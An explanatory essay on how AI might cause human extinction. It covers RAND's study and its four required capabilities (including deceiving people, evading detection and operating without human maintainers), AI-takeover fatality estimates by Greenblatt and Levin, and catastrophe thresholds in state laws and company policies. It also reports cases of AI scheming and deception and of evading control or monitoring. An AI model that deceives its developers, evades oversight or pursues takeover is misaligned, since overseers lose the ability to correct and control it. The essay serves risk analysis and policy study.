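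Where the survivors are and whether their society still functions matter as well as their number. At a death rate of 99.99%, a city of a million people would have a hundred left, with nobody to run the water supply, while an island that the disease never reached would keep its whole population. The study warns that a small population without a functioning society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high "even with a viable surviving human population". It also notes that a capable attacker might combine several methods. Assessing each method separately cannot establish what a combination would do.

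RAND's test excludes much of what most people would call catastrophe. The Observatory points out that the study treats some of the ways AI might help start a nuclear war as serious dangers, and rules them out as extinction risks only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A government would be badly mistaken to read "not an extinction threat" as "not much of a threat."

The team also concluded that in all of their scenarios, extinction would require someone or something to aim for it, and that even then the obstacles would be great. Critch and Tsimerman describe an unintentional omnicide that comes about through an automated economy, but this does not conflict with RAND's conclusion, because RAND did not examine such a scenario. The conclusion about intent holds for nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, and there is no reason to extend it to every other route.

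### Four things an AI would need

From the three scenarios, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon drew up a list of four capabilities. They concluded that an AI without all of them would fail to kill everyone:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories, through the computers that run them
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
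- the ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers

The team set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone, but then made having that objective one of its four requirements. An objective is not a capability in the ordinary sense, and it is the hardest of the four requirements to check. Testers can find out which systems an AI has access to and how persuasive it is, but an AI that is good at deception might hide its objective.

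If all four are necessary, each is an indicator to watch, and a system with all four would be alarming. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed that it can scheme and deceive. On physical systems, RAND has separately warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

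The biggest obstacle to an early attack is probably that the AI would have to survive without people. Someone has to keep the power stations and data centres running, so a disaster that killed most of the workforce would probably shut down the AI as well. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments behind differing opinions on AI risk, reports the similar view of one speaker, who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can maintain itself. If civilisation collapsed in the meantime, the speaker argues, the AI would die out and some humans would survive. This is a good reason to doubt that an early attack would succeed, but a weaker reason for long-term confidence, because an AI that understood its dependence could wait until robots could do the maintenance.

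The indicators would be more useful with thresholds. An AI that forecasts demand for an electricity company and one that could switch off a country's power are both integrated with a key physical system, but only the second should cause much worry. Geist, Dolnick Meyer and colleagues (2026) later took a different approach in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, deriving three indicators of risk from the models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems. Alvin Moon co-wrote both that paper and the extinction study.

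### The case against halting AI

Vermeer argues in Scientific American that stopping AI development makes sense only if people do not care much about the benefits of AI, and that they plainly do. He would not give up those benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe", even human extinction.

He prefers measures that would help whether or not the danger comes from AI: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on substances that heat the planet, and better pandemic surveillance. He also supports AI safety research, even for people who think extinction from AI is far-fetched, because responsible development also reduces smaller but more certain harms.

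These recommendations are sensible, and a reader can accept them without taking a position on extinction. His argument against halting is less convincing. Someone can value the benefits of AI highly and still want to stop if they think the chance of extinction is, say, 5%. A temporary halt would only delay those benefits, although people could die during the delay if AI would have helped to cure diseases. Anyone weighing that harm against the risk of extinction needs at least a rough idea of how likely extinction is, which the RAND team chose not to estimate.

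Of Vermeer's measures, only the safety research might help keep an AI from acquiring the four capabilities. The others would make three known means of killing less dangerous, which helps only if an AI would rely on those means.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Observatory published a reply a month after the study. Its main objection is that anyone who wants power over a population seldom gets it by killing everybody, and only has to break people's ability to resist. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which was enough to make the Netherlands surrender although, by the Observatory's figures, it killed 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or about 0.01%. Under RAND's test, an attack that kills 99.99% of humanity has failed.

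The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and at any pace it chose. In RAND's scenarios, an AI has to kill people while governments are still working and able to stop it, so it has to hide its actions and be ready to manage without people soon afterwards. An AI that had already taken power would have much less to hide. It could also make people maintain its machines until robots replaced them, much as in Critch and Tsimerman's story. It might still need all four of RAND's required capabilities to cause extinction, but not all of them at the start.

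Rotterdam is poor evidence for how many deaths a takeover would require. The German army had already invaded, and the Dutch could expect most of their population to survive an occupation. People who thought surrender meant extinction would have much less reason to give in. The occupation also lasted only five years, because the Allies defeated Germany, whereas the Observatory's argument requires lasting control. (The Observatory does expect that control, once lost to an AI, would probably stay lost.) But the general principle does not depend on Rotterdam, because conquerors have often ruled populations far larger than the number of people they killed. RAND's arithmetic cannot represent that.

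The objection shows that an AI could gain control over whether humanity survives without first being able to kill everyone, so direct killing is the wrong test for whether AI is an existential danger. It gives no estimate of how likely extinction is, because an AI that took control might keep people alive indefinitely, or people might eventually regain control.

The Observatory also objects to RAND's choice of means. It sees no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and thinks the team was trying to predict the plans of something vastly more intelligent than they are. There is some historical support for this objection. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), nuclear weapons increased the destructive power of the world's explosives ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. An equally careful team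 in 1925 could have examined every existing weapon and still missed nuclear weapons. RAND's nuclear verdict also rests on the size of today's arsenals, so similar growth in the future could undermine it.

RAND's approach still has merit. An unknown weapon gives researchers nothing to analyse, and anyone who appeals to one can defend almost any conclusion. Asking for a describable scenario forces people to explain how the last isolated communities would die, a step that is easy to skip. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a case for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, and that evidence of a severe global disaster is not enough. But this approach can only identify dangers that people can describe, so RAND's verdicts put no upper limit on the risk from other dangers.

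A government can use RAND's question to assess whether a particular means of killing would probably leave survivors, and which obstacles could prevent a terrible disaster from causing extinction. The answer cannot show how likely AI is to cause extinction overall, or whether the survivors would have any influence over their future. RAND's test would also miss permanent disempowerment, which, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, need not begin with a disaster.

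Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to do much better before humanity could lose control: plan far ahead on its own, conceal its actions, evade human supervision, gain access to real-world systems and resist attempts to shut it off. Concealment and access to real-world systems are also on RAND's list of what AI would need to cause human extinction. But the Axios list omits arguably the two hardest requirements, which are the goal of exterminating people and the ability to keep running without them. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble the rogue AI some people fear.

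### RAND's later work

RAND has since paid more attention to loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* treats it as a hazard in its own right and calls it "increasingly plausible". The report defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition doesn't require any particular number of deaths. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

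Six months after the extinction study, Vermeer (2025) published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which considers how the United States might fight an AI that had spread around the world. He does not respond to the Observatory's objection there, but he now describes a dangerous AI in a way that makes the objection less pressing. The AI is still integrated with key systems and can still function without human maintainers, but it no longer has to aim at extinction. Its goals need only lead it to threaten people on a large scale, and he counts a threat to the survival of the US government as a reason for extreme action.

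Vermeer examines three such actions: damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global Internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. He does not expect any of them to be reliable. The pulses might wreck infrastructure that people needed to defend themselves, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. An Internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably still be incomplete, and the hunting AI might escape control. He concludes that countries need to plan together before a crisis and, above all, to prevent one. These doubts apply to an AI that has already spread everywhere or is about to. He considered only measures with worldwide reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He left out simpler ones, such as cutting the power to particular data centres,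 which might work well against an AI that had not yet spread.

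## Estimates of how many people would die in an AI takeover

In its objection to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that an AI might take power first and decide humanity's fate afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate that fate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if AI takes over, about half of all living people would die on average, and human extinction would be about 25% likely. He warns that his notes are low-effort and the question is very speculative, but he breaks the totals into parts that others can check.

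Both figures are conditional on a takeover, while public estimates of extinction risk usually aren't. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. His estimate already includes the chance that AI never takes over. If takeover were the only route to extinction, someone who accepted Greenblatt's 25% would have to put the odds of a takeover within the decade above 40% to agree with Hubinger.

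### What counts as takeover, death and extinction

Greenblatt defines *takeover* as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisations. The AIs must be acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and not be under the control of any other group of people, so a dictator who conquered the world with obedient AI would not count. Greenblatt also excludes cases where people trade their power away and the AIs largely keep their side of the deal, and cases where emulated human minds hold an appreciable share of the power.

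Greenblatt defines *death* more broadly than usual. If an AI rewired everyone's brains to approve of it, he would count them all as dead, because the AI would have turned them into very different people without their informed consent. He also counts uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) as death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. *Extinction* means that the takeover causes every human to die in this sense within 300 years, though he expects most of the deaths to come in the first few years. People who knowingly choose to die out do not count.

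Under these definitions, a world could have no biological humans and no deaths if everyone had willingly moved into computers. A reader who thinks uploading always kills the person would estimate more deaths. However, Greenblatt says in the comments on his post that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his numbers.

### Three causes of death

People might die in the takeover itself, because killing many of them could help an AI win or keep power. Earlier failed attempts could kill more. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. He expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would be less certain to win otherwise, but an AI might also spare people to keep human allies for a while.

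Industrial expansion could kill people after an AI takeover, even if the AIs had no wish to harm them. Factories and power plants that kept multiplying might overheat the planet or use up the living things people depend on. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it.

Finally, an AI might actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to killing them. Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of people alive today.

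| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the extinction cases; about 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| An active wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the extinction cases |

*Greenblatt's estimates, given a takeover. The figures for the takeover itself also assume that industrial expansion has not caused extinction.*

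### The low cost of sparing people

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion is as low as 15% because he thinks an AI would give up very little by sparing people. It would mainly lose time, because it would have to build shelters and move people into them before it ruined their surroundings. He guesses that this would take less than a month, and very likely less than a year. An AI that wanted to settle other galaxies would lose a few by waiting, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. Keeping the Earth itself habitable would probably also mean giving up less than a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads perhaps a trillionth.

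An AI with even very slight concern for people might therefore use some of its resources to keep them alive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made the same argument in 2023. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on aims as minor as treating fictional characters well.

Greenblatt suggests that an AI might keep people alive because it cares a little about them for their own sake, or because somebody else offers it something in return. The trading partner could be an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or a distant party that it never meets. The second case is called "acausal trade", in which each side does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do likewise. When a commenter asked how much of his optimism came from each source, Greenblatt guessed 60% from trade and 40% from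 the AI's own concern for people. Most of his optimism therefore depends on the most speculative part of his argument, which his notes do not defend in detail.

He puts the chance of at least a slight motivation at 85%, and the chance that a slight motivation would fail to save people at about 20%. It could fail in three ways:

- The AI is impatient, so a month's delay matters to it much more than a millionth of its resources.
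- Several AIs are racing one another and cannot agree to slow down, so any AI that stopped to protect people would fall far behind.
- The AI makes mistakes or never gets round to its smallest priorities, as human organisations often don't.

Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which Greenblatt rounds to a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough. He then adds a little because the AI might care more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves the 25% chance in the table that expansion kills a large share of people.

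Slight concern for people would prevent far fewer deaths from the other two causes. An AI that needed to kill people to win, or that wanted them dead, would spare them only if it cared about them a great deal.

One commenter objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a slight share of one's wealth on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will fill the fruit bowl with peaches, not set aside 1% of it for apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, and still choose an extra galaxy over human survival. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that leads someone to spend small amounts even when the money could buy a lot elsewhere. He argued that most people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. The dispute is about how an AI's preferences would be structured, so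 it would remain even if keeping humans alive took fewer resources.

### Checking the totals

If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is

1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.22

Simply adding them gives 24%. Greenblatt's "around 25%" is therefore slightly high, but well within the precision of his guesses.

For average deaths, he assumes that about 35% of people die in the 75% of cases without extinction:

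0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The 35% is also roughly consistent with his other figures. These imply that, in cases without extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover kills about 21%. An active wish to kill might add 3%, if "many deaths" means around three quarters of humanity. After adjusting for overlap between these causes, the total is about 36%.

The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. In 2023, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut this to about 20%. He became more pessimistic again after publishing the 2025 notes, and now gives industrial expansion about a 35% chance of killing most people and a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. He did not publish new totals, but the overall chance of extinction can hardly stay at 25% if one of the three causes accounts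 for that much alone.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the leading proponents of a much higher estimate. In their book, they argue that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*). Their prediction is therefore conditional on superintelligence being built, which comes before takeover. In an online supplement to the book, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They say the book's title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

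Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources but argues that the AI still would not do it. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the energy it could collect by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Similarly, an AI with no interest in keeping people alive would have no reason to give up even a tiny share of its energy. People could not count on trading for the sunlight either, because the AI might get more from using it directly than from letting humans live on it and buying what they produced.

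An indifferent AI might also kill people for a reason unrelated to energy. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Christiano replied in the comments that a very powerful AI could protect itself against humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems right for an AI that is already secure, but one that had only just taken over might not want to risk leaving people alive.

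The disagreement over how many people would die is mainly about whether an AI would care about people at all. In the interview *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky accepted that a tiny amount of concern would be enough to save people. But he thinks that instilling a tiny amount is as hard as instilling full concern, just as a computer that ran Windows 11 for only a small fraction of the time would still need all of Windows 11.

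In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions of other preferences, the others would distort it. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they had the technology, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise alter the humans. Even undistorted, the preference could mean many things. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or decide that nearly all life forms count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

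This is a good reason not to expect a pleasant life under an AI that cares slightly. It is a weaker reason to expect death, because people can survive in many kinds of world they would hate. In some of the futures Yudkowsky and Soares describe, humans live on a small artificial planet or under permanent rule by outdated values. Others are hard to classify as survival or death. Greenblatt would count people as dead if an AI edited them heavily enough, and Soares likewise says that replacing humanity with an optimised imitation would count as killing it. Soares also declined to argue with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. Part of his disagreement with Greenblatt is about what counts as survival.

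Estimates also depend on whether AIs would give any weight to human wishes. Greenblatt argues that they might, because they are trained on human culture, and humans give some weight to the wishes of other intelligent beings although nobody designed them to. His critics reply that humans are a single example, and that they evolved in groups whose members had to get along. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so neither side can test its view directly. Given this uncertainty, Christiano in 2023 put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover at about 50%. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improves, but says only that most people "could" then die.

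### Levin's case for few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, thinks superintelligence will probably kill either relatively few people or almost everyone.

His main reason is that people would fight back desperately if an AI's industry were making the planet uninhabitable. They would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to care enough about people to avoid exterminating them but too little to avoid killing billions. Levin adds that societies tend to withstand damage until their defences fail, and then losses rise sharply. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

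He also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. This comparison is less persuasive than the argument about resistance, since passengers share one cabin and one impact, while people live all over the world under different conditions. But the argument about resistance applies mostly to the struggle for power. Under Greenblatt's definition, a takeover is complete only when the AIs hold effectively all power, and by then people may be unable to threaten them.

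Finally, Levin argues that a superintelligence might not weigh what it would gain or lose by killing people. He says that when current AI systems defy people, they have often lapsed into a hallucinating or malicious persona. A superintelligence that behaved similarly might kill everyone, even if sparing them were easy and killing them greatly set back its own plans.

He gives a 29% chance to extinction or to a future in which a tiny fraction of humanity survives in zoo-like conditions. He gives 8% to a toll between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to a toll below 1%. These figures do not assume a takeover. Given one, he says, expected fatalities are around 89%. Levin does not show how he gets there, but the number follows if takeovers make up exactly the 29% and the 8%, and half of humanity dies in the middle cases:

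(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.33 / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

If that is the calculation, it excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Greenblatt's 50% includes. If 13 of Levin's 63 percentage points were nearly bloodless takeovers, his average would drop to 66% without any change in how many deaths he expects overall. The gap between 50% and 89% is therefore a poor measure of how far the two disagree.

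| Estimate | Average share of people killed | Chance that everyone or nearly everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, takeovers without extinction | About 35% | Not given |
| Greenblatt, all takeovers | About 50% | At least 25% |
| Levin, with or without takeover | About 33% | 29% |
| Levin, takeovers only | About 89% | About 78% |

*Levin's 33% and 78% follow from his published figures on the assumptions above.*

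The averages in the first and third rows are almost the same, but Greenblatt's 35% comes entirely from cases in which humanity survives, while Levin's 33% comes almost entirely from cases in which nearly everybody dies. Levin gives only an 8% chance to any toll between 1% and 99%, so someone who planned for the average by preparing to rebuild after losing a third of the population would be planning for something he hardly expects to happen. Parfit's question about the last 1% of humanity is also much more pressing under Levin's forecast.

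### Whether the number should change what people do

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, it makes little practical difference whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. Either way, the survivors would have lost power, and the long-term future would probably be much worse. Levin also thinks the disagreement rarely matters for decisions. Christiano takes a similar view because he finds a chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

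This claim is convincing for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, because a quarter of eight billion people is two billion, far more than any war or pandemic has killed. But it depends on how bad disempowerment is for people who survive, and not everyone thinks it is a disaster. In *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), an online poll on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is too small to show what the public thinks, but it shows that some people who follow the subject closely hold this view. For them, deaths would account for most of the harm in a takeover, so one that killed 90% of people would be more than three times as bad as one that killed 25%.

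The estimated number of deaths also matters for honesty. A commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Warnings of near-certain death may therefore persuade people who would worry less about disempowerment, and if the warnings are wrong, they mislead those people about what they care about most. The commenter compared this to climate activists who say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

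Finally, the causes of death affect which protective measures would be most useful. Greenblatt notes that some measures could save lives during failed takeover attempts even if they did not prevent an eventual takeover. These measures would be more useful if many of the deaths came from such attempts, and of little use if most came from industrial expansion after the AIs had taken over.

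## Where laws and company policies set the threshold for catastrophe

Greenblatt and Levin disagree about how many people an AI takeover would kill, but both think the answer rarely affects what people should do. Legislators, however, have to set a threshold for catastrophe, because companies need to know which risks a law covers. American states have set a low one, defining an AI risk as "catastrophic" if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Risks to the whole of humanity fall into the same category.

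### The state laws

California acted first. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose developers used more than 10^26 computing operations to train them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

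- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which makes the act look much broader than it is. A model that escapes its developer's control is a catastrophic risk under the act only if it might also cause casualties or losses on that scale.

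New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm" with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment replaced this with "catastrophic risk" and lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes it as bringing the act closer to California's. California had made the same cut while SB 53 was still a bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed one draft with a floor of more than 100 people and a later one with a floor of 50.

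Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois is also the first state to require large developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance. The New York act and most of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's is fully in force in December 2026.

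The difference between 50 and 100 people is trivial relative to a world population of eight billion. The agreement among the three states probably matters more, since it lets a company make one assessment of catastrophic risk for all of them.

California also defines a "critical safety incident", which includes some events much smaller than a catastrophe. One is a loss of control that injures a single person. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's act has the same provisions on loss of control and deception, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible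 Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Both states therefore distinguish degrees of harm only below the level of catastrophe.

### The European code and the companies' thresholds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses. Companies that sign it agree to assess "systemic risks", a term from the EU's AI Act for large-scale risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen without anyone being hurt. Under California's act, a model's escape counts as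 catastrophic only if it is combined with mass casualties or losses.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold than the states do. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave nearly the same figures as examples of catastrophe. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe harm" without putting a number on it.

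| Text | Deaths or injuries | Money | Kinds of event or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Help with weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | The same general categories |
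| Illinois SB 315 (mostly from January 2027) | Virtually identical | Virtually identical | Virtually identical |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No number | No number | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself |
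| Anthropic (2023 for the numbers, August 2026 for the kinds) | Thousands killed, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as an example | Misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research; chemical and biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No number | No number | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |

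An accident that killed 500 people could count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 and still fall short of OpenAI's "severe harm". The thresholds may differ partly because they have different consequences. SB 53 mainly makes companies write down, publish and follow their own safety procedures, and Cooley similarly describes the New York act as focused on transparency and reporting rather than on restricting model releases. A low threshold burdens companies less when their main duty is to assess and disclose. A company that has promised to delay a product or lock down its research has more reason to set a higher threshold.

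The companies act on what a model can do, because they cannot count deaths in advance. OpenAI classes capabilities as *high* if they would make existing routes to severe harm much easier and *critical* if they could open new ones. In August 2026 it paused parts of the development of its Astra model, which had crossed the critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Both levels refer to the same severe harm and differ only in how new the danger is, so a critical model need not threaten more lives than a high one.

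Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised the company for abandoning its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. He also objects that it wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that sets no binding rules for how it uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable because AI has repeatedly advanced faster than predicted, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure decide for itself what counts as too dangerous. That is a good reason to have a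 legal minimum as well, even a crude one.

### Reasons for a low floor

A safety law has to make companies act before the worst happens. Bostrom made this argument about existential risks in general. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, made it about AI when she said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The laws apply to a foreseeable risk of 51 casualties, so a developer's duties begin before anyone is hurt. Few engineers could say with confidence that a model might kill a billion people, but they could much more easily judge whether it would help a competent criminal kill a hundred. If the laws covered only risks of a billion deaths, companies could nearly always argue that the laws did not apply to them.

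Smaller disasters also provide evidence. Nobody can keep a record of existential catastrophes, which was Ord's difficulty, but regulators can keep one of thefts, deceptions and injuries. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents every year from January 2027. These summaries will be useful for dangers that grow gradually, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. They may be less useful for a takeover, because an AI waiting for a good opportunity would have reason to avoid causing small incidents first.

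Regulators also need to connect a harm to a company. SB 53 does this by requiring a single incident, a particular kind of conduct and a model that contributed materially to the harm. It excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not contribute materially. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the original RAISE Act was stricter, because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Investigators can trace the causes of a poisoned water supply or a crashed hospital network, but not of human extinction, because no one would survive to investigate.

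These are good reasons for starting at 50, but they do not explain why there is no higher threshold. SB 53 lets companies use "multiple-tiered thresholds" in their own frameworks, so a developer could add a tier for extinction, but the act does not require one. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review several of the act's definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "catastrophic risk".

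### What the single category hides

Under SB 53, an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody is in the same category as one that kills all eight billion people alive. The second has about 157 million times as many victims, not counting future generations. This difference matters most when someone describes a risk as small. A 1% chance of 51 deaths is about half an expected death, while a 1% chance of extinction is 80 million. A regulator who knows only that the chance of a "catastrophe" is 1% cannot tell which of these to prepare for.

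The single-incident requirement also excludes much of what earlier authors feared. The slow starvation in Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional story would be hard to trace to one incident or one model. A thousand separate accidents that each killed 20 people would not qualify either, despite 20,000 deaths. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which could include the American side of a war between automated armies. Permanent disempowerment would not legally count as a catastrophe unless it also caused casualties or property losses on the required scale.

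None of the seven texts has a separate tier for extinction. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, came closest. It included existential risk in its description of catastrophic risk but didn't give it a separate threshold.

Irreversible harm gets a little more attention. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The EU code lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can make a risk systemic. Anthropic's August report makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from its internal use of AI. In each case, irreversibility affects whether a danger belongs in the category or how to argue about it, but doesn't create a higher category with stricter rules.

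The thresholds take almost no account of damage to society's ability to respond. The state laws treat a hospital or a power station like any other property. A cyberattack that shut down a region's emergency services but caused $900 million in damage and 50 or fewer casualties would fall below the threshold, even if the region could no longer cope with an ordinary flood. The EU code gives this kind of damage more weight, at least in its reporting deadlines. Companies have two days to give an initial report of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, compared with ten for a death. But the code has no measure of how much damage a society could take before it could no longer recover.

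A tier for extinction would be hard to write because legislators would need to specify what evidence puts a model in it, and RAND's researchers could not settle whether even an engineered pandemic belonged there. A tier for harm that people could not stop or undo seems more practical. Engineers can test whether they can shut a system down, and the test doesn't require predicting how many people would die if they failed.

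### METR's check of Anthropic's verdict

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. In one such assessment, an August 2026 report covering its models as of 15 July, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

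Anthropic bases that rating on several claims. It considers it unlikely that its models are hiding strong abilities. It expects little harm from known forms of misalignment, and thinks it very unlikely that a model is severely and broadly misaligned without anyone having noticed. If a model were misaligned in a known way, or only in certain situations, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It is less sure about undetected broad misalignment, where it calls prevention only "somewhat likely". The company also included a review of the assessment by Claude, its own AI model. A favourable review from Claude would be weak evidence, since a misaligned model would have a motive to approve.

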